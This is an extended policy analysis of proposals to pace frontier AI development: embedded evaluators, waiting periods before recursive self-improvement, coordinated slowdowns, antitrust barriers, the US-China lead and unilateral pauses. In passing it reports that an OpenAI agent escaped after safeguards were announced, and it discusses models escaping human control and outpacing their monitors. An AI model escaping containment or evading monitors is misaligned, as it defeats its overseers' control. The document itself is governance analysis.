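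Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started to give METR this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have desks and equipment at the company and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took just over eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and accepted no payment, though Bot Mutiny notes that it got free use of AI models for the work.

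METR publishes its findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, and Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. In return, METR can disclose that Anthropic had information removed and say whether its conclusions depended on that information. METR used this right in November to reveal how much Anthropic had cut from its assessment.

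Those cuts matter more because evaluators have no settled standard to check a company against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety. Nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to be proved false. An auditor can confirm that a bank holds the cash it reports because both agree on what counts as cash. Until AI evaluators have a similar shared standard, other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it, which they can't do if the company has removed it.

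Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison fits evaluators' access much better than their power. A bank examiner reports to a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. METR can publish a damning report, but nobody has to act on it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and METR's staff are too close to the industry. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

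Gyges is right about authority. But METR has shown more independence since he wrote in September. In November it reported that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, which an evaluator trying to please its host would probably not have written. Even evaluators with full legal powers can miss things, though. More than a hundred federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank lost over $6 billion on derivatives.

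Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Yet Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need to be independent and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Accenture has a different kind of financial interest, because it earns money by helping businesses deploy AI. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

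### Fourteen days or ninety?

Amodei's most precise principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thinks no company should allow full recursive self-improvement, but companies have for years used models for more limited work, such as writing code that filters training data. He would separate the two with a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable frontier model to make future ones more capable. An agency could lengthen the period substantially.

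To see how much a wait slows progress, suppose a company takes T days to get from one generation of models to the next, and the wait adds w days to each. A generation then takes T + w days instead of T, so the pace falls by

w / (T + w).

| Days per generation without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 13% slower | 40% slower | 50% slower |
| 30 | 32% slower | 67% slower | 75% slower |
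| 10 | 58% slower | 86% slower | 90% slower |

A fixed wait between AI generations slows a company most when it is moving fastest, which is the best argument for it. If AI cut the time needed to develop a generation to 10 days, a company could produce 36 generations in a year with no wait, 15 with a 14-day wait and three with a 90-day wait. Amodei says the wait would keep self-improvement from "accelerating out of control", according to BNN Bloomberg.

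The percentages in the table are upper limits, because staff and the company's older models continue doing research during the wait. If research with the older models goes at a fraction f of the speed that the new model would allow, each wait delays research by only w × (1 − f) days, which replaces w in the formula. If a generation takes 90 days and the older models allow half the speed, a 14-day wait slows progress by 7% and a 90-day wait by 33%. If they allow 80% of the speed, the figures are 3% and 17%.

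A company could weaken the rule further by deciding that some models don't count. Anthropic's wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier", so a series of small improvements might never trigger it.

The wait could still help safety catch up a little, which the arithmetic doesn't include. Anthropic's rule covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so for two weeks its best model could work on alignment while older models did the capability research. However, the two kinds of research are hard to separate. For example, a training method that makes agents follow instructions more reliably makes them both safer and more useful.

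Lifland has tried to forecast the effect with a model of AI progress. He projects that a 14-day wait, kept up while AI takes over research, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. His figures are middle estimates from a wide range, but they suggest that even the longer wait would delay these milestones by only months.

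### The six-week delay

Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run is an early, voluntary version of the fifth principle. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. No incident prompted the decision. The company is using the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights against theft. Theft could defeat the purpose of pacing, since a thief would have the model at once and no reason to wait before using it.

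Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff out of reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), as Rojas reported. Some now work on alignment. The reassignment could slow Anthropic more than the delay does, because the delay covers only one training run, while these people worked in the teams that develop its most capable models.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and already planned to spend those weeks on their later training. Another commenter replied that somebody would blow the whistle if so. METR's staff could also check, but they might not be able to publish the evidence, because Anthropic treats information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

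Even a genuine delay may push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to Lifland's model, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is probably small because other research continues, so Anthropic will start in January with better methods than it had in November. Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" can still be right about Anthropic's position in the race, because a company can lose much of its lead over a rival without much change in the date when somebody builds a dangerous model.

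### How much time is enough?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the September essay, he wrote that Amodei wanted to slow to 50 when he ought to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström changed the 50 to 85 in response to the November essay. If older models allow half the speed of new ones, the formula for 90-day generations gives about 84 km/h, close to his revised figure.

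He also calculates that if AI passed beyond human control after six more generations, and nothing happened during the 14-day waits, humanity would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He suspects that six generations is too many, which would make the gain smaller.

A 90-day wait would add 540 days, or about a year and a half, over the same six generations. That is within the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. The 14-day wait would need 26 generations to add one year, even if all research stopped during every wait. Amodei calls the 14-day wait a "first small step", and by his own estimate of the time needed, it can't be much more. Lifland still sees some value in it as practice for a longer wait.

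Mowshowitz objects to a deeper assumption in the essays. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz calls this a belief in "operational excellence", the idea that competent work and moderate caution will be enough. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, other than their economic and social effects. The evidence from 2026 is mixed even for this limited claim, since an OpenAI agent escaped a month after the company announced better safeguards. Systems more capable than the people and models monitoring them will be harder to contain.

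Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, even with AI doing much of the safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes an international deal is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused to slow down, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing.

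He also prefers a different method of pacing, a limit on the computing power companies can use for AI research. Counting chips is easier for an inspector than judging whether a model's safety has kept up with its capability. But Carlsmith's point about algorithms applies here too, so the limit would have to tighten as researchers learned to do more with the same chips.

Amodei, quoted by the Associated Press, argues against a full stop on the grounds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. The first point is a strong reason for democracies not to stop alone for long. It doesn't count against a stop that China verifiably joined, which Lifland wants to negotiate, though Amodei can fairly doubt that China would agree to one. A temporary stop would cause deaths by delaying AI's benefits, but it would not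 forfeit those benefits.

The disagreement is therefore about whether people can learn to build superintelligence safely in the time available. Amodei wants an extra year or two, but he also says that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, slowing down in the US would use up the American lead before it provided the extra time he wants, unless export controls lengthened the lead or China also slowed down.

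## Can rival companies slow down together?

Anthropic can't gain the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research by slowing down alone, because its rivals could use the time to overtake it. In September 2026, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, ideally in coordination with other large developers, though some of them might carry on at full speed, according to The News International's *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releases.

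In January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said at the Davos forum that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, and Amodei had agreed, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In September, the leaders of four rival companies expressed the same wish on the same day.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei published his first pacing essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12. Elon Musk endorsed it within about an hour, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m., according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

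| Company | What its leader said | What the company has done since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: "We must slow the pace" | Let METR's evaluators in, put off its next pretraining run and began a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones |
| SpaceXAI | Musk: "Dario is right" | Its parent, SpaceX, joined the White House Accord |
| OpenAI | Altman: "we need to pace the frontier" | Paused training after an agent escaped, joined the accord and called for shared limits on superintelligence |
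| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: the essay "points towards the right path forward" | Released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks; Google joined the accord |

None of the three replies gave a speed, a date or a condition for slowing down, and Hassabis wrote that the details still needed working through. He chairs Google DeepMind but no longer runs it, so his support didn't commit the lab's management to anything. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), Altman accepted that focusing on safety would have a downside, but thought it worthwhile to keep people confident in American companies. Musk's support was the least expected because he had stayed out of the industry's recent appeals, though he signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

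Only Anthropic's steps seem to have resulted from the essay. OpenAI paused because of the escape and would probably have done so without the essay. In late November, Altman and Amodei were both still asking for limits that would bind every company, which suggests that the four had not agreed on any.

### When slowing down pays

Suppose two companies must each choose whether to slow down or race. The table gives one company's score for each outcome.

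| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 4 | 1 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival slows. On average, slowing is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so slowing is better if p is greater than one half. In this version, each company mainly needs reassurance that the other will slow. A credible promise or a visible delay raises p, and once both companies are confident enough, neither gains by cheating.

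If the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 2 + 3p, always one point more than slowing. A company would then race even if it were certain that its rival would slow down. Both companies end up with 2, although each would have scored 4 if both had slowed down. This version is the prisoner's dilemma, the label Axios applied to the AI companies in July.

Which version applies depends on whether a company would rather win alone than slow down together, and that depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Anyone who believes that should score racing alone below 4, since the winner would probably die with everyone else. A company that thinks the danger is small and expects the winner to keep most of a vast market would score it well above 4.

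In the July petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Slowing alone scores 1 in both versions, so this pressure would exist in either, and the petition doesn't settle which is right.

Inspection can turn the second version into something like the first. Suppose a company that races in secret has a chance v of being found out early. If it is, its rival races too and the cheat gets 2 instead of 5. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − v) + 2v on average, or 5 − 3v. This is less than the 4 it gets by complying if v is above one third, so fairly weak inspection would be enough between two companies that otherwise trusted each other to comply. If racing alone were worth 10, inspectors would have to catch more than three cheats in four. These scores are invented, but they show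 why a company that expects to gain enormously from racing alone needs much closer watching.

Adding companies makes agreement harder. If a company has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four do is about 41%. Each rival would have to be more than 84% likely to slow down for the chance of all four doing so to exceed 50%.

### Why an agreement might be illegal

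Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

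Even a court that weighs an agreement's benefits might not count safety as one. An American engineering association once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for people. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mainly on people who aren't party to any sale. But a company that tested this would risk years in court and triple damages.

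The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The scheme raises little legal concern if each company decides for itself whether to stop. It is harder to defend if each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, because one company's failed test can then halt another's product. A formal agreement between the companies carries the most legal risk.

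The features that make a pause believable also make it easier to attack in court. Rivals will trust a written commitment with notification, inspection and penalties more than a post on X, but a plaintiff could use the same document to prove that an agreement exists.

On September 18, before the companies had reached any agreement to slow down, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them, arguing that they had already illegally agreed to do so and had made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs' evidence includes the endorsements of September 12 and the July petition. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object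 to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

The case looks weak on the public evidence. Endorsing an essay is different from agreeing on what to do, and the endorsements contained no terms that anyone could break. The suit can still discourage cooperation, because companies would have to meet to work out such terms, and a plaintiff could use those meetings as evidence.

### What an exemption would need

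In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from competition law, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some senators, however, tried to add an exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

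Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that want both stricter regulation and permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But a company could sincerely want both, since it might need a way to cooperate in the years before Congress passed a law. Ferguson's suspicion is a much better argument against a broad antitrust exemption, which could let the largest companies set rules that keep smaller ones out.

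Most competition experts who answered a survey in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many would prefer government guidance, such as a Justice Department letter reviewing a plan in advance. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves companies more room than the debate suggests. But Justice Department reviews often take months, according to Just Security, and by then the model that prompted the request might be finished.

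Federal antitrust guidance is probably enough for sharing security warnings or testing methods. It is much less reassuring for a joint slowdown, because it doesn't bind state attorneys general or stop customers from suing. Congress would have to provide protection from those suits. A narrow exemption could cover one named activity, such as a waiting period before companies use new models in research, and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. It could also expire after a few years and have a public official decide when the slowdown starts and ends.

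A law requiring every frontier company to stop at certain thresholds would be simpler because, as Felstead points out, obeying the law is not a conspiracy. The law would also change the game in the tables, since a company would no longer have to guess what its rivals would do.

### Rivals that cheat or stay out

Outsiders can't judge from launch dates whether a company has slowed down. *America First*, an essay on open models, notes that a company can delay its public releases without slowing its internal progress much. Evaluators embedded in the company could see whether its internal progress had slowed, but rivals would need to trust their findings without seeing the secrets behind them. If every company used the same evaluator, that evaluator could tell the others only whether each had kept to the agreed limit.

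The companies would also have to agree on what starts the slowdown, what ends it and who settles disputes. Without that, a company could believe it was complying while its rivals thought it was cheating, and the rivals would respond as if it had cheated.

Four endorsements also leave out a large part of the industry. In late July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, organised a letter supporting open weights, which Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Google and OpenAI have therefore supported both pacing and open models, which is consistent as long as nobody publishes the weights of the most dangerous models.

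A company that stays out of an agreement is a problem only if it is close behind those that join. During a one-year slowdown, the others could ignore a developer two years behind for most of the year, but one three months behind would pass them within a few months. In July, Hassabis proposed an industry-funded standards body that would test models before release under federal oversight. Its reviews could start as voluntary and later become binding. That could bring in American holdouts, but the body would have no authority over Chinese ones.

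### How far the American lead goes

Amodei accepts that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have", and he estimates that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If U.S. companies slow down by more than that, he writes, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed U.S. models by an average of seven months since 2023.

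America's lead in computing power is much larger. Anthropic calls it substantial in a policy paper on competition with China. According to The Decoder, the paper cites a forecast that Huawei will have 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones partly because Chinese companies use smuggled chips and access American computing power through foreign data centres. Amodei also wants to restrict distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

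A little arithmetic makes Amodei's limit precise. Suppose American companies are L months ahead and cut their speed to a fraction s of normal, while Chinese developers work at a fraction c of their normal speed. The gap closes by c − s months every month, so China catches up after L/(c − s) months. By then the slowdown has put American progress back by

L × (1 − s) / (c − s) months.

If China continues at full speed, c is 1 and the delay equals the lead, L, no matter how gradually or sharply the Americans slow down. For example, a nine-month lead allows a delay of nine months.

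But c might be less than 1. *America First* argues that pacing American companies would probably slow the progress of open models elsewhere too. If developers elsewhere learn a lot from American models, they'll have less to learn from when those models improve more slowly. Suppose American companies halved their speed and Chinese speed fell to three-quarters of its current level as a result. The same nine-month lead would then allow a delay of 18 months, which is within the range Amodei wants. Nobody has measured this effect well, and Chinese development could instead speed up if companies there saw a chance to overtake and invested more.

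David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, was among those arguing on September 12 that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. That evening he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". His argument about adversaries is strong against a long slowdown in America alone, but much weaker against one shorter than America's lead. Anthropic has since partly met his challenge by delaying a training run, which no law required it to do.

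Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks what being ahead in AI means, since a better model doesn't automatically give a country more factories, energy or allies. If AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume America would still control it. This is a good objection to treating the lead as all that matters, but the military worry remains. A model that finds security flaws faster than anyone can fix them could be dangerous in anyone's hands, even for a few months.

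Some people in China describe the race much as Americans do. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in a personal blog post that if he slacked off, other companies' models would advance anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that Liu especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu doesn't speak for DeepSeek or the Chinese government. Still, an American promise to slow down will do little to raise p if Chinese researchers think it is meant to keep them behind.

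Some experts want an agreement like those for nuclear arms control, with inspections and limits on both sides, according to Fortune (2026). Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours lengthening the American lead first, partly to gain leverage in such negotiations. This might work, since China has little reason to make concessions if it expects to catch up soon. It could also convince Chinese leaders that America wants a slowdown only once it has won.

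### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". This offered a way out of the race that didn't require everyone to slow down. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

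If Amodei is right to expect powerful AI between mid-2027 and mid-2028, Anthropic could already meet that condition. OpenAI could answer that it is just as close, or that Anthropic doesn't share its values, and the charter leaves both judgments to OpenAI. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was still releasing models that competed with Anthropic's. The promise would also be awkward to carry out, whatever weight OpenAI now gives it. The charter leaves the specifics to agreements with the other project, and an agreement between two leading companies to stop competing is what the Sherman Act is meant to prevent.

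### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have joined the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November.

The accord is broader than the September endorsements because it includes Meta and Nvidia. Reuters reported on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

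Safety teams and auditors don't slow a company down. But if somebody later set a limit on the speed of AI development, auditors at all six companies could check whether the companies were following it. How well that works will depend largely on whether auditors can see how companies use unreleased models and can tell anyone what they find.

### Bills before Congress

Congress could set that limit. Members had put forward several proposals by early December 2026, but none was law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the first three in the table. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

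| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar | Outlaws superintelligence and pauses advanced AI development |

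Requiring approval before release would not cover a company's internal tests. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei and Altman say they want, because the government could hold every American company to the same pace. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

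## Should one company stop alone?

Some people who fear superintelligence think the careful companies should stop now, without waiting for Congress or their rivals. The blogger Scott Alexander named this position SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") in his essay *Against SURA*. The argument over it lasted through November and into December 2026.

Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's definition of SURA, which consists of three demands. Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them. Employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on alignment and think their employer is better than its competitors. A country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects other countries to keep racing. Alexander complains that SURA comes with "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue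 anyway".

Others use the term more narrowly. Vitalik Buterin uses SURA to mean an employee immediately leaving a reckless company and explaining why to the world's media and governments. That is a much smaller step than a whole company halting its research, and a person could easily support one and oppose the other.

### Why Alexander opposes it

Alexander's first choice, which he calls plan A, is a global pause in AI development. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that humanity's chances depend largely on plan C, in which the careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to work on safety at the end. He therefore wants people to work for plan A without ruining plan C.

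In Buterin's summary, plan C also includes a joint pause. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to stop together and put all their effort into making one AI safe before the careless companies catch up.

This works only if the careful companies are still ahead when the dangerous moment comes. If they stop today, they use up their lead while models are relatively weak, before they need it. An earlier comment by Alexander on the Effective Altruism Forum helps explain why he values the late months so highly. He assumed that models would make large advances every few months for about a year before they made them every few days, if they ever did. He thought much depended on whether "10,000 copies of GPT-6 working for a subjective century" could solve alignment. If they could, a month with those copies is worth far more than a month without them.

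Mass resignations could hurt plan C too. In the same comment, Alexander pointed out that AI companies already have alignment teams and presumably hold meetings to set their budgets. Employees who quit can't argue for more alignment funding in those meetings.

Decker agrees with Alexander and adds an argument about timing. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in at least the next three years, partly because no AI could survive doing so without robots to replace human workers. If he's right, a pause now would protect people from models that will later look as harmless as GPT-2. But his forecast also weakens the case for saving the lead, because a company that is a few months ahead in 2026 may well lose that lead by 2029 even if it never pauses.

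Decker also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that they have solved alignment, so a "pause" until someone does would be permanent. This is a good objection to a pause with that condition. Plan C avoids the problem only because it has a deadline, at which point the company releases its AI with whatever evidence it has.

Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that plan A is unlikely. But some of the technical doubt about plan A may be unnecessary. *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an October report by a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. The group concluded that a global pause of at least a decade is feasible if world leaders would want one as long as they could trust others to pause or catch cheats within a reasonable time. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier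 models, and most or all existing chips would gradually be replaced with ones that can run approved models but are impractical for training new ones. If the group is right, the main thing missing is leaders who want a pause. The second half of SURA, raising awareness, is meant to produce them.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving is the chief scientist of Resolution, a new AI safety organisation, and previously worked at several AI labs and Britain's AI Security Institute. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea, and that Alexander admits this well into his own essay. In Irving's stronger version, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stops all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capability research too, and moves the affected staff to alignment and products. If others don't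 follow, the company resumes training.

A company acting alone can also define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating one definition for several companies that organise their research differently. The company can offer to strengthen the definition later and make it more compatible with what other companies and countries do.

This version does include a plan for what happens if the race continues. It also avoids Decker's objection about permanence, since the company resumes in response to its rivals' actions and doesn't have to prove it has solved alignment.

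Irving also disagrees with Alexander about promises. He argues that getting a company to promise to pause if its rivals do is not always easier than getting it to pause alone, even though a company willing to stop alone should be even happier to stop with others. To keep the promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, and companies don't tend to do that. Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow down if others verifiably did so fits his point, because no rival has yet done anything that would test the statement.

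Irving's plan has some of the same ambiguity, since somebody still has to judge whether the rivals have followed. But the company will already have stopped by then, so it will need a reason to resume training, whereas a company that has only made a promise will keep training for as long as it can't tell what its rivals are doing. The paused company will be under great pressure to find a reason, so it should write down beforehand what would justify resuming.

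### Six months ahead, three months stopped

Here is how such a pause might go for a company that is six months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for three months. The numbers are invented, and a six-month lead is generous because the American companies are so close together.

| Time | What the company does | What it looks for | Lead if the rival keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Stops frontier training, publishes its conditions for resuming and lets outside evaluators confirm the stop | – | 6 months |
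| Month 1 | Moves training staff to alignment and products | A rival's promise to stop by a stated date | 5 months |
| Month 2 | Offers rivals a shared definition of the pause | Rivals giving evaluators access to their training records | 4 months |
| Month 3 | Resumes or extends the pause | Evaluators' confirmation that a rival has stopped | 3 months |

If the rival carries on, the company loses about half its lead. It would lose less if it stopped only large training runs and kept looking for better methods in small experiments, but its rivals would have less reason to be impressed. It could lose more if researchers who wanted to train models left for companies that were still training them.

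If one company pauses for three months and no other company follows, the pause doesn't change when a careless rival builds something dangerous. The company does three months of alignment work now instead of at the end of the race. Whether this is a bad exchange depends on how much more researchers could do in those later months than they can now.

Suppose one late month of alignment research is worth k months of today's research. If nobody follows, the company gives up 3k months' worth and gets 3, a net loss of 3(k − 1). If its rivals do follow, suppose that everyone slows down enough to gain 12 months of research at today's speed, and the company keeps its lead. With a chance p that the rivals follow, the pause is worthwhile on average if

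12p > 3(k − 1)(1 − p),

which simplifies to p > (k − 1)/(k + 3).

| Value of a late month, in months of today's research (k) | Chance of rivals following that makes the pause worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any chance at all |
| 2 | More than 20% |
| 5 | More than 50% |
| 10 | More than 69% |

Someone who expects AI to do most alignment research should therefore be much harder to persuade than someone who thinks human judgement will remain the bottleneck. But the calculation is too favourable to plan C because it assumes that the company would use the months it saved for alignment research. If there is only an even chance of that, a late month counted as worth five is worth two and a half on average, and the required chance of rivals following falls from 50% to 27%.

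Stopping alone would also give the company evidence about whether its rivals are sincere. Their leaders endorsed pacing in September but didn't say when they would slow down. Suppose the company thinks there is an even chance that a rival is sincere. It expects a sincere rival to follow within three months 60% of the time, and an insincere one 5% of the time. If the rival follows in that time, the chance that it is sincere rises to about 92%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 30%, because a sincere rival may have needed longer to persuade its board.

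A new frontier training run by a rival would be a good reason to resume, if evaluators could see it, but a product launch in the second month would be a poor one, because the rival probably trained that model before the pause began. The hardest case is a rival that promises to stop but lets nobody check. The company should probably treat that rival as still racing, and say so when it announces the pause.

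Some rivals might pause too while others kept going. If the nearest rival stopped a month after the company did, that rival would end up five months behind. A second rival that began eight months behind and never slowed would also be five months behind after three months. The company could then pause for two more months before the second rival came within three months of it.

Countries have tried conditional pauses with nuclear tests. The Soviet Union unilaterally stopped testing in August 1985 and extended its pause several times, but the United States went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. President Kennedy had more success in June 1963, when he promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests, although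 they had already been negotiating for years. AI companies would find it harder to respond to each other's pauses, because instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from far away and nothing comparable exists for a training run.

Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run comes close to testing Irving's idea. The company acted alone and moved staff to alignment, but it will resume when it is satisfied with its own safety progress, whether or not anyone else has slowed down.

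### Do resignations work?

Mowshowitz doesn't accept that campaigners have to choose between the two plans. He thinks most of the actions help both, though each helps one more than the other. He grants that SURA could damage plan C if everyone carried it out in full. He is unsure about smaller steps, but he expects reasonable versions to help even plan C on balance.

He is much more confident about resignations, and writes that quitting a major lab while raising the alarm "obviously works". Jacob Coxon's departure in September got people's attention, but it is less clear that it changed what any company did.

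The harm a resignation does also depends on who resigns. A company can replace most engineers, but a senior safety researcher whom the chief executive trusts may be the only person arguing for a later launch. Her resignation would make more news than an engineer's and do more damage to plan C.

Some people want to go further and make the work shameful. An online comment, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working...*, calls for public moral judgement of the people who lead, work in, fund or lobby for the industry, or defend it on social media. Decker warns that this would make companies stop listening. If critics say that no decent person may work at an AI lab, he argues, the labs will treat every warning as a ploy, like a ceasefire offer from an enemy who needs time to regroup.

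He may be right about executives, but stigma could still affect companies by making it harder for them to recruit. Amodei says rival companies quickly take an interest in a safety practice when candidates turn them down for lacking it. If so, companies will probably also notice when good candidates refuse to work for any of them.

### What evidence could settle

Much of the dispute is about facts, such as the size of a company's lead and how rivals would respond to a pause. The lead is the easiest to establish, since an evaluator with access to two companies could compare their unreleased models. Nobody can know in advance how rivals would respond, but a company could find out by pausing for three months, without giving up much if its lead is longer than that.

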